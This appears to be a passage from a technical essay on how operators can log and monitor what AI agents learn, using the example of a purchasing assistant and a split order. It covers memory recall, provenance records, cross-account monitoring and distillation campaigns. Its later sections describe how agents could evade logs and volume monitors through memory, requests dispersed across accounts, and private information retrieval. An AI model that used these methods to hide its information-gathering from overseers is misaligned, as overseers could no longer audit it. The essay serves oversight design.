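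Caches, which hide repeat requests from the search service, are easier to deal with. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) used records from agents in commercial use and found that keeping results for ten minutes removed 35.2% of redundant searches by a question-answering agent and 11.65% of redundant page fetches by another agent. *Cortex* (2025) argues that agents need caches that match queries by meaning. With such a cache, an agent that searches for "who approves bridge maintenance purchases" could get the stored answer to an earlier, differently worded question, and the search service would have a record of only the earlier question.

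The operator can log each request before it reaches the cache, and users would not notice. But the search service and the city would see repeat requests only if the operator turned the cache off. That would slow everyone down, since the search cache saved 27 hours of waiting in total, or 19.3% of all time spent on searches.

The same approach works for a folder of downloaded documents if the operator runs the search tool. It doesn't work when someone runs the model and keeps the folder on their own computer.

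### How memory turns one fetch into many uses

Persistent memory is a store of notes that outlasts a session. *MemLineage* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The agent saves an entry when the user asks or when it decides something is worth keeping. Later, a recall step searches the store, picks a limited number of entries that seem relevant, and inserts them into the next prompt. If the harness runs this step automatically, the model can receive a fact without requesting it.

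Suppose the materials-design assistant helps with an honest order on March 3. It runs its three purchasing searches, which the operator logs, and saves a note: "Head of bridges office approves. Second signature above $10,000." On June 9, someone else at the company asks it to arrange a $40,000 sealant purchase. The harness finds the note and adds it to the prompt. This gives the assistant the limit, but the June 9 log contains no purchasing queries. If the operator keeps logs for 30 days, it deleted the March entries two months ago.

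Memory therefore removes one advantage of runtime knowledge, which is that an operator can discard what the agent fetched by ending the session. It also makes an empty log harder to interpret, because the agent may have read the answer in an old note, recalled it from training or guessed it.

The note may not show where its contents came from, either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that when an agent condenses its records into a summary, the summary can lose the sources and still score well on tests of recall. Even a note with a source attached can mislead an investigator, because some of the support for a memory may lie outside that source (*Memory Is a Derivation*, 2026). For example, the assistant's note might link to the city's purchasing page even though the name of the approving office came from a user.

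Deleting the note may not remove the knowledge. Ding and colleagues explain that existing methods of forgetting tend to change one copy of a record and leave summaries made from it untouched. A suspicious operator who deleted the signature limit in April could find the agent using it again in June.

Research on these problems lags behind research on making memory useful. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how an agent used it, 66 with forgetting, and only 27 with undoing the effects of a bad record.

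### Does logging memory reads restore the record?

A log of reads would fill the most obvious gap by showing that the June session received the note. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such a log should record what triggered the retrieval, which notes came back, where they originally came from, why the software rated them relevant, whether they were still valid, and which claims and actions they led to.

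A note's origin has to be recorded before the note is read. Wang and colleagues therefore want every note to carry its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, and how the agent changed the material, for example by summarizing it. With both records, an investigator could trace the June order to the note, and the note to the March searches. If the assistant saved the note without a source, the investigator could see only the note's text.

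None of the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed could fully check its notes against the evidence for them. Security tools that monitor memory from outside came closest, but their findings about a note don't last beyond the session.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more durable design. The platform records each note's origin in metadata that the note's writer can't alter, and a summary that mixes sources can't gain authority from the more trusted ones. This is meant to prevent untrusted web text from being used to authorize risky actions, but the same metadata would help an investigator trace what an agent knew.

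Even a perfect read log is weaker evidence of what a model was looking for than a search log. The model writes its own search queries, so they give some indication of what it was trying to find. An automatic recall step returns whatever matches the conversation, so an assistant that discusses bridges all day may receive the purchasing note dozens of times without using it. The log would show that the assistant had the fact available, but not whether it was looking for that fact.

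Reads do give the operator another chance to intervene. A gate on the memory store could withhold the note in June, even though nobody objected to the searches in March. Notes could also expire after 30 days, so the assistant would have to search again, adding new entries to the log. The three repeat searches would cost about 51 cents at the full price calculated earlier, and the user would get the current limit instead of an old one. But the assistant would also forget things users expected it to remember.

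The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. A memory store may contain a user's preferences, plans and past mistakes, and a log that copies every note creates a second copy of this material. If a user asks the operator to delete a memory, the operator must either delete the logged copies too, losing part of the record, or keep them against the user's wishes. Logging only an identifier for each note would be less intrusive, but the identifier is of little use once the note is deleted.

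A log of the memory tool also misses notes that the agent keeps elsewhere. If the assistant writes the signature limit into an ordinary project file, that file serves as memory, so the operator would have to log what the agent reads from files as well.

### Documents that answer more than the question

Agents usually fetch pages, which contain much more than the fact they need. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) measured this with a small search agent that answered questions from Wikipedia. Delivering whole pages took 6.9 to 15.5 times as many bytes as the agent consumed.

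The city's purchasing manual is an extreme case. It is one megabyte long, or about 250,000 tokens, and answers all three of the assistant's questions along with hundreds of others. A log of queries might contain only "city purchasing manual".

An operator can store the full text, which shows everything the agent could have read, or have the search tool return only the passages that match each query. In the second case, the assistant would need a separate query for the signature limit, so the log would be more informative. Developers may choose to return passages just to save money. In the same tests, a cache of whole pages caused 13 to 41 times as much traffic to the original source as a cache of passages with the same capacity.

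Honest users would lose some context. A supplier's assistant that received only the sentence about the $10,000 limit might miss the rule in the next sentence that orders within 30 days count together. A passage can also still contain answers that nobody asked for, as the third search result in the sample log did.

An agent that makes more queries doesn't necessarily learn more, either. In *Semantics Delivery Network*, 30.5% of the queries after the first in a task were exact repeats. Even when a query was new, the agent had already retrieved 32% to 55% of the passages it returned. An operator measuring how much an agent has learned should therefore count new passages instead of queries.

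### Requests spread over sessions, accounts and agents

An agent that delegates its work may give each of the three purchasing questions to a different helper. Each helper's log then contains one routine question. A user who asks one question on Monday and another on Thursday creates the same pattern.

Within its own system, an operator can easily monitor requests that are split across helpers or sessions. The harness can give every helper the same task number and link sessions from the same project, so that a monitor reads all the requests together. Users lose little except some privacy between projects. But the task number does not carry over to requests made through another account or company.

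Requests can be spread across thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual on its own. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned.

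Anthropic identified these campaigns, so activity spread across accounts on that scale can be detected. Three questions about purchasing, each from a different account, would be much harder to connect, because thousands of unrelated users might ask the same things in the same week.

Providers can pool requests to look for connections between them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulations. A monitor that compared related requests across accounts caught 65.8% of dispersed cyberattacks, while one that read each conversation separately caught 55%. Both wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations.

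On a service with 4 million sessions, that false-alarm rate would produce about 59,000 false alerts, which would take seven people a year to review at 15 minutes each. Pooling also requires the provider to compare requests from unrelated customers, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to store nothing. Verifying customers' identities would make extra accounts harder to open, but honest customers would have to give up their anonymity. Neither measure helps if the requests go to different providers that don't share records.

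### Unlogged channels and innocent questions

An agent can learn the signature limit without a search, from a pasted manual, an email from an official or an error message from an order form. The general remedy is to route every input through the harness, log it there, and block any connection the operator has not approved. The operator also has to test the block, since Anthropic found that its models had used configuration mistakes in its test environments.

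This gives users less privacy, because the log now includes their files and correspondence. It is also somewhat less convenient, because the agent can't use a new program until somebody approves it. The log still won't show what the agent inferred from a delay or a refusal.

Questions that could be innocent, such as the order-splitter's, are a problem even when the log is complete. The operator could ask users what the information is for, but honest users would have to write a sentence of explanation, and it wouldn't stop anyone willing to lie. The operator could also have a person approve each order, but that would delay every purchase, and the reviewer would notice a split order only by looking at the earlier ones too.

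### Why hiding a request takes volume

An agent, or the person directing it, might want to hide from a website which page it needs. The theory of private information retrieval studies how much communication this takes. In the basic version, a server holds a database of *n* bits, and a user wants one of them without letting the server learn which. The user could download the whole database. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *Private Information Retrieval*, first presented in 1995, that with a single server and perfect secrecy, no method uses substantially less communication.

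The proof is short:

1. A database of *n* bits can have 2ⁿ different contents. Suppose the user and the server could have fewer than 2ⁿ different conversations about a given item.
2. Then at least two different databases could lead to exactly the same conversation.
3. Those two databases differ in at least one bit. Perfect secrecy requires that the same conversation could also have taken place if the user had wanted that bit.
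4. But the user works out the answer from the conversation, so the answer would be the same for both databases, and wrong for one of them.

There must therefore be at least 2ⁿ possible conversations, and it takes *n* bits to tell that many apart.

Suppose the city's website has 2,000 pages of 10 kilobytes each. If the assistant openly fetches the page with the signature limit, it downloads 10 kilobytes and the log shows which page it fetched. To hide its choice completely, it has to download all 20 megabytes, 2,000 times as much. The log then doesn't show which page mattered, but the volume stands out. An operator who has both a log and a volume limit can cover much more than with either alone, because the log is most informative about agents that fetch little and the limit works best against those that fetch a lot.

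Chor and colleagues note that a user can also hide its interest partially, by revealing which part of the database it wants but not which item. Under a volume limit of 20 pages, the assistant can hide the page it wants among at most 19 others, so an investigator has 20 pages to consider instead of 2,000.

The assistant can download less if it has already saved some pages. *Private Information Retrieval with Side Information* (Kadhe, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) shows that a user who already holds *M* of the *K* items in a database can hide a request for one more by downloading the equivalent of *K*/(*M* + 1) items, rounded up. With nine of the city's pages saved, the assistant would need 200 pages' worth of data instead of 2,000. To also hide which pages it had saved, it would need *K* − *M* pages' worth, or 1,991.

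The large saving depends on the server not knowing which nine pages the assistant has. A log of earlier fetches would reveal them, which is another reason to keep one. The saving also disappears when the user wants many items. Li and Gastpar (2018) proved in *Single-Server Multi-Message Private Information Retrieval with Side Information* that privately fetching more items than one already holds, or more than about the square root of the total number, effectively means downloading everything else in the database.

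The lesson about volume is much weaker without its two main assumptions, a single server and perfect secrecy. If two servers hold the same pages and don't share the requests they receive, the user can send one a random set of page numbers and the other the same set with the wanted page added or removed. Each server combines the pages in its set into one block and returns it. The combining operation cancels out anything that appears twice, so when the user combines the two blocks, only the wanted page is left. Each server has received only a random set. For the city's website, this takes about 20.5 kilobytes, roughly twice as much as an open request and far too little to trigger a volume alarm.

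Perfect secrecy hides a request even from a server with unlimited computing power. Cryptography can hide a request from a single server with realistic computing power, using far less communication than a full download. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) presents a document search of this kind that takes as little as 0.098 seconds. It hides from the server both the search terms and which documents the user receives, and the size of each message does not depend on the query.

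These schemes have practical limits, so some of the original lesson still holds. The server has to run the protocol, and ordinary websites don't. In the type of protocol that Nguyen and colleagues use, the server also sends the whole collection to the user's computer during setup, so the large transfer still happens once. The schemes hide what the agent reads only from the server, so an operator that runs the agent's harness can still log the text as it enters the context window.

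The theory also concerns only which item a user wants. An order-splitter has little reason to hide an interest in a page that every supplier reads. If the whole purchasing manual is only one megabyte, downloading all of it is easy and looks normal. However, download volume exposes an agent that hides its interest in one record among millions, such as the inspection report for a particular bridge in a national database.
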